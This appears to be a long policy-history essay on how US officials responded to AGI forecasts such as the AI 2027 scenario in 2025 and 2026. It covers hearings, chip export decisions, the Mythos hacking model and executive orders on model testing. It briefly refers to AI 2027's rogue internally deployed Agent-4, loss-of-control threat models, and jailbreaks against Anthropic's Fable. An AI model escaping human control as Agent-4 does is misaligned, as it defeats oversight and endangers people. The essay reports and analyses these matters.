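Vance talked about AI at the end of an interview in Rome with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, released on 21 May 2025. He said, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", but added that he had not listened to the podcast (Douthat, 2025, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*). He named neither the paper nor its author, but Douthat had just mentioned that his previous guest was prophesying "imminent AI-driven doom". That guest was Kokotajlo (Douthat, 2025, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*). Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence* (2026) states as fact that Vance read AI 2027, which is a safe inference, though we don't know how much of it he read.

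Vance discussed the arms race and the danger to computer security. He worried that "we could wake up very soon in a world where there is no cybersecurity" and where bank accounts were no longer safe. That danger resembles what Agent-2 can do in AI 2027, but officials had worried about hacking for years, so he could have thought of it without the scenario.

Douthat asked Vance how likely it was that AI would transform the economy while he and Trump were in office. Vance gave no odds. He said that there were more bank tellers than when cash machines arrived, and that AI might let truck drivers work better hours and sleep more. When Douthat pointed out that this implied relatively slow change, Vance agreed. In the interview Vance skipped, Kokotajlo had answered this kind of argument by saying that workers who lost jobs to earlier machines could move to new jobs, but AGI could do those jobs too.

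Vance worried most that teenagers might prefer chatbots to each other. In AI 2027, one American in ten comes to consider an AI a close friend, but this is a passing detail. Vance's concern seems to come from his views on marriage and family, which he had discussed earlier in the interview.

Douthat then asked whether the US government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and turned from loss of control to competition with China. He asked, "if we take a pause, does the PRC not take a pause", and would Americans then be "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI"?

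This reverses the story in AI 2027, which Vance had read. In the scenario, China asks for the pause and the United States refuses. AI 2027 warns against reasoning much like Vance's, which it gives to the people who want to keep Agent-4 running. They argue that stopping would hand the lead to China.

Vance had a point, because the United States might lose its lead if it stopped alone in the paper's scenario, and AI 2027 did not explain how to get a treaty that both sides could trust. He also left open whether to pause, a softer position than he had taken in Paris. He hoped that Pope Leo would provide moral leadership on AI, because he thought the American government was not equipped to.

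The interview is unusually good evidence that a senior official had encountered the San Francisco argument directly, and fairly good evidence that he did not share its timeline. There is no sign that he acted on the argument. The administration's AI Action Plan, released two months later, mentions neither AGI nor loss of control.

### Two races at the China committee

On 25 June 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Jack Clark of Anthropic said he expected truly transformative AI by about the end of 2026 and asked for a federal framework for it. Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who by then lobbied on advanced AI, warned about superintelligence. Representative Jill Tokuda said Beall had made clear in his testimony that superintelligence was one of the largest existential threats the country faced.

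Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* quotes several members who seemed to have absorbed the argument. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, said that AI, whether American or Chinese, "should not be released until we know it's safe". He was working on an AGI Safety Act that would require AGI to share human values and obey the laws that apply to people. Dusty Johnson, a Republican, suspected that the testimony had "scared the hell out of many of these committee members". Nathaniel Moran asked about the risks of automated AI research, which briefings usually leave out.

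Tokuda asked whether China or Russia might lose control of their own systems, and whether the whole world might have to deal with an independent AGI. Vance had treated loss of control and China as competing worries, but her question implied that an accident in China would endanger Americans too. This gives the United States a reason to want Chinese developers to be careful, which the usual framing of AI as a race does not.

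Krishnamoorthi's rule would not have prevented the disaster in AI 2027, because OpenBrain never releases Agent-4, which does its damage while in use inside the company. British officials in the story learn nothing about OpenBrain's newest systems because the company has promised to share only the models it releases. Most people think of product safety in terms of release, which works badly if the most dangerous use of an AI system is building the next one.

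The committee was also more ready to act on China than on AGI. That week Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a bill to keep Chinese AI models out of the federal government, while the AGI Safety Act was still only a plan.

In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, a talk to technologists who had come to Washington, Beall recalled that many people who worried about AGI, including some in the room, had thought it dangerous to discuss the subject in Washington. They called it an "info hazard", knowledge that does harm by spreading, because officials who understood AGI might rush to build it. Beall thought this silence had left many in Washington unaware that AGI could come soon, or inclined to dismiss the idea.

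This can only be part of the explanation, because Bay Area donors had been paying for AI expertise in Washington since 2019, and senators had heard about the risk of extinction from AI in 2023. But the fear he described was real and not foolish. In 2024 the China commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI, which was close to what the people who stayed silent had feared.

Beall described two races, one with China for economic and military power and one to learn to control superintelligence before someone builds it. "We must dominate the first without triggering disaster in the second," he said, and he thought the country had perhaps three years. He wanted tighter export controls and many more deals to supply allies with American AI. He also wanted alignment research on the scale of the Manhattan Project and an AGI treaty with China, because he thought nobody could win the AGI race, only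 survive it.

The distinction is useful, but both races use the same chips, companies and models, so it's hard to move fast in one and slowly in the other. An official can also easily accept the part about dominating China and leave the treaty for later.

Transformer's headline was probably too hopeful, since asking an informed question at a hearing takes much less commitment than drafting a law. Nick Marsh later wrote in *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post on the AI 2027 authors' blog, that "only a handful of individuals across all three branches of government" understood what was happening. He proposed a joint House and Senate committee on AGI, with its own staff and the power to subpoena company leaders. Marsh wanted the government to do more, so he had some reason to emphasise how little it knew.

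### A bill and a committee

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who had led the 2023 hearings, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would require developers of the most powerful models to have the Energy Department test them before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. It would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold from Biden's 2023 order. The tests would cover loss of control as well as weapons and foreign theft. The department would also have to suggest how the government could manage superintelligence, with nationalisation among the options.

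The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which did not advance it that year. The bill addressed the San Francisco argument more seriously than anything else before Congress in 2025, but it's weak evidence that either senator believed in short timelines. Hawley had distrusted large technology companies for years, and Blumenthal had wanted licences for powerful models since 2023. Testing before deployment would also make sense to someone worried only about hacking and biological weapons.

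The provision that became law, section 1535 of the defence act Trump signed in December 2025, was much milder. It gave the Pentagon until 1 April 2026 to set up its AGI planning group, formally the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, and imposed no requirements on the companies building such systems.

The drafters probably did not believe the scenario in AI 2027. The committee's mandate lapses at the end of 2027, the same month superintelligence arrives in the scenario, and someone who took that date seriously would be unlikely to end the committee's planning then.

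### Why a story travelled further than a forecast

The AI 2027 story reached a much wider audience than the long technical supplements explaining its forecasts, or the AGI forecasts that had been public for years. Rodriguez and Cox put its readership in the millions. It also quickly reached people who work on security. Within two weeks of its release, Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025) discussed it in *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report*, a podcast episode from Lawfare, a national security publication.

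Kokotajlo told a reader of AI Futures Project's blog that the authors' first priority was to be correct and their second was to explain their ideas clearly to a wide audience. He called targeting powerful groups "maybe third priority". The wide audience they reached included a columnist whom the vice president was willing to talk to.

AI 2027 shows officials responding to advances in AI, whereas most forecasts give a date for a technical milestone and leave officials to work out what it means for them. In the story, a staff member drafts a memo of options, the president asks whether the AI is really on America's side, and somebody has to vote. The story also explains how automated research could make a lead of a few months matter.

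The usual objection is that vivid details make a story seem more likely, even though each added detail makes it less likely. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11%. In the early 1980s, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union would then break down. They asked another group how likely a breakdown was for any reason. The first group gave higher estimates, even though the second question included the first scenario. According to a commenter on the authors' blog, Gary Marcus called AI 2027 narrative masquerading as forecasting, and the economist Tyler Cowen thought it should have been submitted to a journal.

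Lifland told AXRP that vague claims are more likely to be true, but that it is valuable to work through a specific case "even if a particular one is unlikely". The foreword to AI 2027 compares the exercise to the American military's war games about Taiwan, which are useful even though no war would follow the script. AI 2027 also offered prizes for rival scenarios. Its predictions are detailed enough for anyone to check, and they were roughly right about the gap with China and wrong about what the Chinese government would do by mid-2026.

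This is a good defence of writing the story, but it is less convincing about how people would read it. AI 2027 has a year in its title, and many readers took it for a confident prediction. Vance made a different mistake. He repeated the part about China, which he already believed, without taking up the date or becoming overconfident in the plot.

The chapters on China may therefore be the riskiest for readers in Washington. In 2024 the China commission had offered no evidence that China was racing to build AGI. AI 2027 offered little either, but it depicts such a race in detail, including the power plant beside China's largest datacentre. A reader who already suspected that China was racing could easily remember those scenes as fact.

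## A White House that doubted AGI but kept the race, August 2025 to March 2026

On 9 August 2025, four months after AI 2027 appeared, President Trump's AI adviser David Sacks wrote on social media that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". OpenAI had just released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing. Sacks no longer saw any sign of a sudden leap to superintelligence, but he still wanted America to win the AI race. Over the next few months, the administration used that race to justify selling better chips to China and challenging state AI laws.

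### Sacks's case against a rapid takeoff

Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025), a post on an economics blog, reprints Sacks's argument in full. Sacks wrote that the best models had similar test scores, that companies kept overtaking each other, and that models were starting to specialise. The doomers, he said, had instead expected one leading model to improve itself, leave the others behind and quickly become "a godlike superintelligence". He thought competition among five American companies at the frontier would prevent any one company or government from controlling AI. He called predictions of mass job losses "as overhyped as AGI itself", because people still had to set a model's goals, prompt it heavily and check its work. He added that all this could change.

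This was a fair description of the industry in August 2025, but weak evidence against the theory he was attacking. Forecasters who expect a rapid takeoff think it will start once AI does most AI research. In AI 2027 that doesn't happen until mid-2027, so close competition in 2025 is compatible with the scenario. If AI were doing most of the research and progress still hadn't accelerated, that would count heavily against the theory.

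GPT-5 was also poor evidence of a slowdown. *GPT-5's botched launch has serious consequences*, published in Transformer, argued that OpenAI had given the name to a modest refinement, although people expected each new number to mean a much larger model. GPT-5 was exactly on trend in METR's measurements of how long a task AI can do. METR also found that AI agents often wrote code that worked but needed more effort before anyone could use it, so the trend may overstate how useful the models were.

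*GPT-5 The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* describes Washington quickly deciding that AGI was "no longer a worry". Sriram Krishnan, who worked for Sacks at the White House, wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been harmful and was "now effectively proven wrong". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, thought this reasonable only if "imminent" meant within about a year. He compared Krishnan's conclusion to hearing in 1906 that a great-power war was becoming more likely, then deciding in 1911 that the danger had passed. He also quoted a commentator who thought OpenAI could have given the name GPT-5 to an earlier model, or waited a few months and given it to the one that had just won gold in international mathematics and programming contests, so Krishnan's evidence depended partly on how OpenAI named its models.

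Officials who had worked on AI for Trump didn't all agree. Dean Ball, who left the White House in August 2025, wrote soon afterwards that it would be "horrendously irresponsible" not to think seriously about transformative AI.

### Victory as market share

Krishnan told a conference in September 2025 that "the metric is market share" for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025). He wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. One way to measure this would be to count tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, though counting them on Chinese systems would be very hard.

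Trump's AI Action Plan had made much the same argument that July. Unlike Leopold Aschenbrenner's race to automate AI research, a contest for market share has no end point, because a country can later lose the customers it wins. Krishnan compared the current period to the internet in the 1990s. But Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025) also quotes him as seeing a chance of "an insurmountable lead", which is harder to explain if customers can switch.

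### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks blamed Americans' widespread dislike of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist donors, according to *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025). Sacks's source was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who had mapped hundreds of groups concerned with AI risk. She estimated that a few donors had given these groups more than $1 billion, and that Open Philanthropy had given by far the most. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

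Some of the donors' money had paid for advice to Congress and federal agencies, but the poll doesn't show that the donors changed public opinion. Americans and Chinese people differ in many other ways, including how freely they can criticise government policy. A better test would compare the United States with similar countries where these donors spent little.

Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worried about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, while the billionaires had other main concerns. He also argued that a risk doesn't become less serious because rich people believe in it. Open Philanthropy replied that leaders across the political spectrum saw unprecedented risks in AI. Sacks had a background in venture capital, so dismissing forecasts because of who paid for them would also cast doubt on his own.

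### Two decisions on chips

Nvidia designed the H20 chip to stay within American limits on sales to China. Trump blocked its sale there anyway on 9 April 2025, according to TrendForce (2025), then reversed himself in July. The Commerce Department began issuing licences on 8 August, two days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met the president. On 11 August, Trump confirmed that Nvidia and its rival AMD would give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. He said he had asked for 20%, and he called the H20 "obsolete", according to Associated Press' *'We negotiated a little deal'* (2025).

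On 8 December Trump went much further and approved sales of the H200 to China in return for 25% of the revenue, though he still excluded Nvidia's newest chips, Blackwell and the coming Rubin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) took effect on 15 January. Officials would now judge each application on its merits instead of presuming they would refuse it. Sellers have to certify that exports won't delay American orders and that Chinese sales of a chip won't exceed half of its American sales. Buyers have to keep out unauthorised remote users, and an independent American laboratory has to test samples before the chips leave the country.

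At the same time, the government raised tariffs on chips of the same performance, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). Nvidia's chips mostly come from Taiwan and would have to enter the United States for testing, so the government may have planned to collect its share through the tariff. Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute had told the Associated Press that a charge on export revenue was an unconstitutional tax.

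### Why timelines matter for chip sales

Suppose, with invented numbers, that selling these chips reduces the United States' advantage by two points a year for three years, because Chinese developers can train better models. After that it adds one point a year, because Huawei has lost the customers and revenue it needed to grow. The United States is six points worse off after three years, breaks even after nine and is better off from then on. Someone who accepts these numbers should oppose the sale if they expect AI to be decisive within three years, but support it if they expect a twenty-year contest for customers.

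The administration's case was mostly about the later years. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wanted to sell Chinese developers only America's "fourth best" chips, but enough of them to get the developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Krishnan argued that every Nvidia sale takes revenue from Huawei and slows its development. He also thought the quantities of H20s were too small to matter, since one of Elon Musk's companies planned to run a million of the much better Blackwell chips.

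In a July 2025 letter opposing H20 sales to China, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), 20 policy experts and former officials argued that the H20 was excellent at running finished models, and better at it than a chip the government wouldn't let China buy. They expected the Chinese military to benefit, and warned that every H20 used manufacturing capacity that American companies needed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic thought the sales would fail even by Krishnan's standard, because better Chinese models would compete with American ones for the same customers.

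The H200 was a much larger concession. Chris McGuire calculated in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that it was more than six times as powerful as the best American chip then available in China. He expected Huawei to need at least two years to make anything better. He estimated that three million H200s would at least triple the computing power China could add in 2026. Under the limit the administration later set, Nvidia could sell China that many only if it had shipped six million to American customers.

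Lutnick's plan also depended on China being willing to become addicted to American chips. Chinese authorities found his remark insulting and then told companies to stop ordering H20s, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Tells Tech Giants to Halt Nvidia H20 Orders*. Sacks concluded in September that China was "not desperate for our chips". Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* suggested that China might be bluffing to get better chips. Huawei had announced a system with more than 520,000 of its new chips for 2026, but analysts expected China to make enough advanced memory that year for at most 300,000 of an older chip.

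Both readings are awkward for the administration. If China didn't need the chips, selling them would win few customers. If China did need them, it would probably buy them only until Huawei caught up, the years that worry people with short timelines.

The H200 decision is therefore fairly good evidence that the administration did not act on a belief in short timelines. The H20 decision is weaker evidence, since someone with that belief might have tolerated small sales of a limited chip. But Trump may not have considered timelines at all. He talked about jobs and revenue, and Lutnick linked the H20 to a deal on Chinese rare earth magnets. White House technology staff reportedly hadn't reviewed the revenue-sharing plan.

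Opposing the sales shows much less about what someone believes. The 20 signatories of the July letter gave no date for AGI, and their military argument didn't depend on one. Michael Horowitz, writing with McGuire, called the contest for market share "a marathon, not a sprint", but thought military competition could peak sooner. He cited American officers' belief that China wants to be able to invade Taiwan by 2027, a short deadline unrelated to AGI.

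### One winner and fifty states

On the day he approved H200 sales, Trump also promised an executive order against state AI laws. In a post quoted by LexisNexis (2025), he wrote that America was "beating ALL COUNTRIES" but wouldn't stay ahead for long if 50 states made their own rules. He signed the order on 11 December. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state laws and the Commerce Department to list the problematic ones. It also threatened to withhold broadband money from some states.

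At the signing, Trump said "there's only going to be one winner", according to ClickOrlando's *Trump signs executive order to block state AI regulations* (2025). He argued that Chinese companies could get approval from one central government, while American companies might need it from fifty states. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent calling the contest "pass/fail versus China".

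Congress had been less persuaded by this argument. The Senate voted 99–1 in July against a pause on state AI laws, and Republicans failed to get a similar measure into the December defence bill. Trump then issued an executive order because he couldn't get a law through Congress. By March 2026 his officials had missed their deadline for listing the state laws they objected to.

There is little sign that a belief in short timelines caused the order. OpenAI and Google had asked for relief from state laws in March 2025, and any company selling across the country would prefer one set of rules. Someone who expected AGI soon could even favour state laws, since Congress had passed no general AI safety law.

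Trump's claim about one winner fits badly with his advisers' views. A single winner makes sense if the first country to automate AI research gains a lead that nobody can close. Sacks had rejected that mechanism in August and praised the absence of a dominant company. If victory means market share, both countries could stay in the race, with America holding 60% of the market and China 30%. Trump may have meant only that one country would be ahead, but that is a much weaker reason to override the states.

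The AI critic Gary Marcus argues that the one-winner premise came from Silicon Valley, and the chronology gives his claim some support. By mid-2024, Aschenbrenner and Sam Altman had both described AI as a contest that democracies had to win. Sacks and Krishnan also came from Silicon Valley.

But Eric Schmidt's commission had told Congress in 2021 that America "must win", and its argument didn't rely on AGI. Worry about Chinese technology was even older. Silicon Valley probably supplied the strongest argument for a single winner, but the phrase "one winner" is so common that Trump could have got it from almost anywhere.

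### What the sceptics got right

In March 2025, the month Ben Buchanan's interview appeared, the writer Eryk Salvaggio published an article about why policymakers act as if AGI were near. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin research group, later suggested one reason in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025). It said that warnings about extinction can look neutral to powerful people because everyone wants humanity to survive, whereas harms happening now force them to make politically harder choices. AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that AI's promoters and those who fear extinction both help sustain the idea of an all-powerful AI.

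These criticisms fit Aschenbrenner's essays and parts of the Biden administration fairly well, but they don't explain Sacks, who dismissed AGI and still saw AI as a race with China. Trump's officials targeted the states that were regulating AI, though some critics of AGI hype might have hoped that doubt about AGI would make Washington calmer about China or more interested in present harms.

Jon Lindsay, a scholar of military technology at Georgia Tech, was the most confident of the sceptics. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (Lindsay, 2025), he put the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at "approximately zero". He argued that AI companies and defence contractors profit from exaggerating AGI's prospects, and that machines don't care about anything. In his view, AI can collect data and guide weapons, but deciding what a war is for still takes human judgement. He worried more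 about officers trusting AI too much, and about a financial crash if investors lost faith in it.

Progress in 2026 made some of the sceptics' claims outdated. Thane Ruthenis, who commented on Mowshowitz's post, had tried the models of 2025 on mathematical research and become surer than ever that language models would not lead to AGI. The AI-written proofs of November 2026 showed how quickly his experience had gone out of date. Sacks's description of models as needing constant prompting and checking also became less accurate once they could often finish a day's software work. Krishnan's verdict of "proven wrong" was also mistaken.

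Other claims have held up better. No company was far ahead of its rivals, and the November proofs came from both Anthropic and OpenAI. AI was still much weaker than people at inventing new training methods, which matters more for a takeoff than writing code does. Lindsay's point about judgement in war is partly philosophical, and no mathematical proof could refute it. But it doesn't justify odds near zero for 2041, because an AI could do most intellectual work without caring about the result.

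The believers had made mistakes too. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Mowshowitz estimated that the figure was about 40% that September, though it was unclear whether Amodei had meant all code or only Anthropic's. A year after the prediction, TIME reported that Claude was writing 70% to 90% of the code Anthropic used to develop its future models.

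### Jokes in Washington

Transformer's *The fuse is lit on the intelligence explosion* repeated that figure in March 2026. Shakeel Hashim wrote in it that anyone who mentioned recursive self-improvement in Washington would probably hear "chuckles and Skynet jokes", a reference to the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films, while in San Francisco the mood turned sombre. The Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger had called recursive self-improvement "a present phenomenon", at least in the broadest sense. OpenAI was aiming for a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

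Hashim was generalising from his own conversations, and not everyone in Washington laughed at the idea of automating AI research. Representative Nathaniel Moran had asked about it at the China committee's hearing in June 2025. The San Francisco researchers weren't certain about it themselves. OpenAI's best model solved only 8% of the problems in a test based on obstacles the company's researchers had met. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, saw a 10% chance that AI research would be fully automated by the end of 2026.

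Hashim wanted governments to require AI companies to report how much of their research AI was already doing. Even the companies were struggling to measure this, and Anthropic had admitted that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed the company's danger thresholds for AI research.

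## Mythos and the return of model testing, April to August 2026

On 7 April 2026, a few weeks after Shakeel Hashim described jokes in Washington about recursive self-improvement, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release to the public. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws in software and working out how to exploit them. By mid-June, President Trump had signed an order on testing such models before release, and his commerce secretary had forced a newer Anthropic model off the market.

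### What Mythos could do

Most large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an attacker crash a machine or take it over. Finding these used to take rare expertise. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Mythos, with almost no human guidance, had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. Mythos also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

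Anthropic gave the model to partners such as Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could fix their software before anyone else had a similar model. But in early May, Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 already matched Mythos's abilities.

Mythos probably persuaded officials whom forecasts had not persuaded, because they could check what it did. Developers had already patched the three flaws described above. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Microsoft products, so the government soon had evidence of its own. A flaw in a bank's software is a problem whatever AI does next, so officials did not have to accept a theory about scaling laws or automated research to take it seriously. Agencies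 and laws already existed to deal with hacking, whereas no department is responsible for AI escaping human control. Hacking also fit the instruction Howard Lutnick gave the American testing institute when he renamed it in 2025, which was to work on "demonstrable risks".

### Amodei goes to the White House

Anthropic was in court against the Pentagon at the time. The Pentagon had declared the company a "supply chain risk" because Dario Amodei would not let the military use its models for mass surveillance or to develop autonomous weapons. Trump had told all agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but that order was on hold because of the litigation.

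Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, met Amodei anyway that April. Axios' *Scoop* reported that both sides wanted to keep the Pentagon dispute separate. Officials feared that hackers could use a model like Mythos to break into the financial system, and the Treasury wanted access to Mythos. Afterwards the White House said the meeting had covered the balance between innovation and "ensuring safety". The administration had removed the word "safety" from the institute's name ten months earlier.

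Some officials suspected a sales technique. One told Axios that Anthropic was "using this Mythos cyber weapon to find friendly ears in the government", and that it was succeeding. Anthropic did need allies in government, and it had also said in its announcement that Mythos was another reason for the United States and its allies to keep "a decisive lead" in AI. But the flaws were real, and Anthropic was giving up sales to the public by holding the model back.

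At the end of April the Office of the National Cyber Director, led by Sean Cairncross, began negotiating with AI companies over an executive order. In early May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, examine their models early, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done under Biden. Some officials wanted something stricter, and Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that they publicly compared the plan to an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that decides which medicines Americans can buy.

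### Who stopped the order, and who revived it

Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, with technology executives present. That morning he got a phone call from David Sacks, who had stepped down as his AI adviser in March. Officials had believed that Sacks supported the order, but according to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, he had begun to worry the night before that voluntary reviews could become compulsory. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) quotes a source who called the order "just something doomers wanted". Trump postponed it, telling reporters that "we're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to get in the way of that lead.

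The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also talked Trump out of signing. The Jakarta Post's *Who killed Trump's AI order?* (2026) reported that Musk and Meta, Zuckerberg's company, denied this and said the men had spoken to Trump only after he made his decision. Sacks's role is better established. Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the companies the order would affect most, had favoured it.

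TechCentral.ie's *Division in the White House after Trump scraps executive order on AI* (2026), which summarises a Politico report, describes three camps. Sacks wanted the lightest rules, and Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that he had allies on the National Economic Council and among the vice president's staff. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos. Wiles and Bessent wanted companies to give the government a first look voluntarily. Cairncross was trying to protect the government without upsetting the industry. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* reports that Bessent thought Cairncross was too slow, while Cairncross thought the Treasury was too involved.

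Sacks and Hegseth both cited competition with China but reached opposite conclusions. Sacks thought rules would slow American companies, while Hegseth feared China would get hold of the models. In these accounts, nobody in the White House based an argument on when AGI would arrive or on the danger of losing control of AI.

Trump signed a revised order on 2 June, without a ceremony. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) identifies two notable changes. Officials had added the commerce secretary to the list of people to consult, and the government would have a model for up to 30 days, rather than 90, before its developer gave it to other trusted partners. Some in the industry had wanted 14 days.

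The shorter testing period, 30 days rather than 90, made the order easier to reconcile with a race against China. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated that recent Chinese open models were four to seven months behind at hacking. Ninety days would use up about three quarters of a four-month lead, and 30 days about a quarter. However, a company can keep training its next model while the government tests the current one, so the delay hurts its sales more than its technical progress. People who repair software also have to wait for the model.

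### How the order compares with Biden's

The official text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers some of the same ground as Biden's 2023 order.

| | Biden, October 2023 | Trump, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | More than 10²⁶ operations in training | Hacking ability above a threshold chosen by the NSA's director |
| Duties | Companies had to report on training, security and safety tests | None; companies may offer the government early access |
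| Who tests | The companies, which send in their results | The government |
| Secrecy | A published threshold | Classified tests |
| Dangers | Weapons, cyberattacks and evasion of human control | Cyberattacks |

Testing what a model can do is a better guide to danger than counting the operations used to train it. A hacking test identifies models that are good at hacking, whatever their size, and remains useful as algorithms improve. But a company can calculate the number of operations before training starts, whereas it can't test hacking ability until some version of the model exists. A hacking test also reveals little about whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or do AI research by itself.

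Policy experts disagreed about who had won. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* concluded that people who wanted to accelerate AI still dominated the White House. It also noted that the Treasury would run a new clearinghouse for software flaws, while departments with much more cybersecurity expertise would only advise. But Dean Ball, the former Trump official, called the order "a fairly major win for the safety contingent" in a reaction quoted in Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

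Ball meant this as a criticism. He thought the order was "clearly teeing up the infrastructure for a model licensing regime", and he called the secrecy about how the voluntary system would work "egregious". Trump's officials had tried to answer the licensing objection in advance with a clause stating that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises compulsory licensing or clearance. That clause limits what officials can do under this order but doesn't bind Congress or the next president. Once the NSA has a test, a threshold and staff who know how to use them, making the test compulsory is a fairly small step. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) makes a similar point, describing an order that is voluntary in form but builds "significant institutional architecture".

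Ball is probably right about what the machinery makes possible, but it is less clear that the government should therefore do without it. In an emergency, such as the one that arose within weeks, officials may still decide to act, and if they can't measure how dangerous a model is, they will have to guess.

### The withdrawal of Fable

In June Anthropic released Fable 5, a model with safeguards against misuse. CAISI had reportedly tested it beforehand and not told the company to hold it back. Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reconstructed what happened next, mostly from reports by unnamed sources.

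Researchers at Amazon got Fable to disclose flaws in some software code and told Anthropic. An independent security expert thought the findings were not very serious. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned them on a previously scheduled call with administration officials, who were alarmed and put Amazon in touch with Bessent. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw Fable and the related Mythos 5 for all users, with little explanation. Anthropic argued that the danger was small, but Bessent and Cairncross were not persuaded, and Trump approved export controls on the model. Amodei told Lutnick that this meant Anthropic couldn't have the model out, and Lutnick replied that that was the point.

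It is still uncertain whether the government feared a real security threat or acted partly out of irritation. The White House believed the South Korean company SK Telecom had ties to China and was already annoyed that Anthropic had given it Mythos. Cybersecurity experts led by Alex Stamos, Meta's former security chief, asked the administration to restore access to Fable because they thought the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers.

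Ball had been right that compulsory control was close, but Lutnick imposed it through the government's existing power over exports, not through the order Ball had criticised. The clause against licensing did not cover that power. Axios described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other companies. The government had published no standard, so a developer couldn't know in advance what would get a model withdrawn.

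Anthropic sent senior staff to Washington, where they and the government discussed how to judge the seriousness of a jailbreak (a way around a model's safeguards). They considered how far a jailbreak got past the safeguards, which abilities it exposed and what damage could follow. Anthropic strengthened its security, and the government let the models return. At that month's G7 summit, leaders of allied countries reportedly discussed a scheme to guarantee their own access to such models.

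The White House then asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, which came out in stages. In Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), Sacks objected that Trump had promised a year earlier to win the race by being "pro-innovation", and warned, "We deviate from that strategy at our peril."

### The unpublished framework

Trump's order gave officials until 1 August to design the voluntary testing system. They finished it around then but did not publish it. On 4 August they went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and some smaller companies, according to *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026).

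Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* compiles the known details, which come from leaks. The framework covers models with "state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks" but doesn't clearly define either term. It exempted open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Within about a week, the White House planned to include them once they could hack as well as Mythos, according to Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race*.

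Its treatment of models that companies use internally is stranger. Officials reportedly encouraged companies not to share a model until it was nearly ready for the public, and barred employees from using it once it had been shared. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, pointed out that companies might therefore run earlier and less safe versions in-house. In June, the policy analyst Dave Kasten had already asked how much internal use the government would see, since Anthropic had been using Mythos for about a month before officials knew it existed. Agent-4, the rogue system in AI 2027, is also a model that its developer uses internally.

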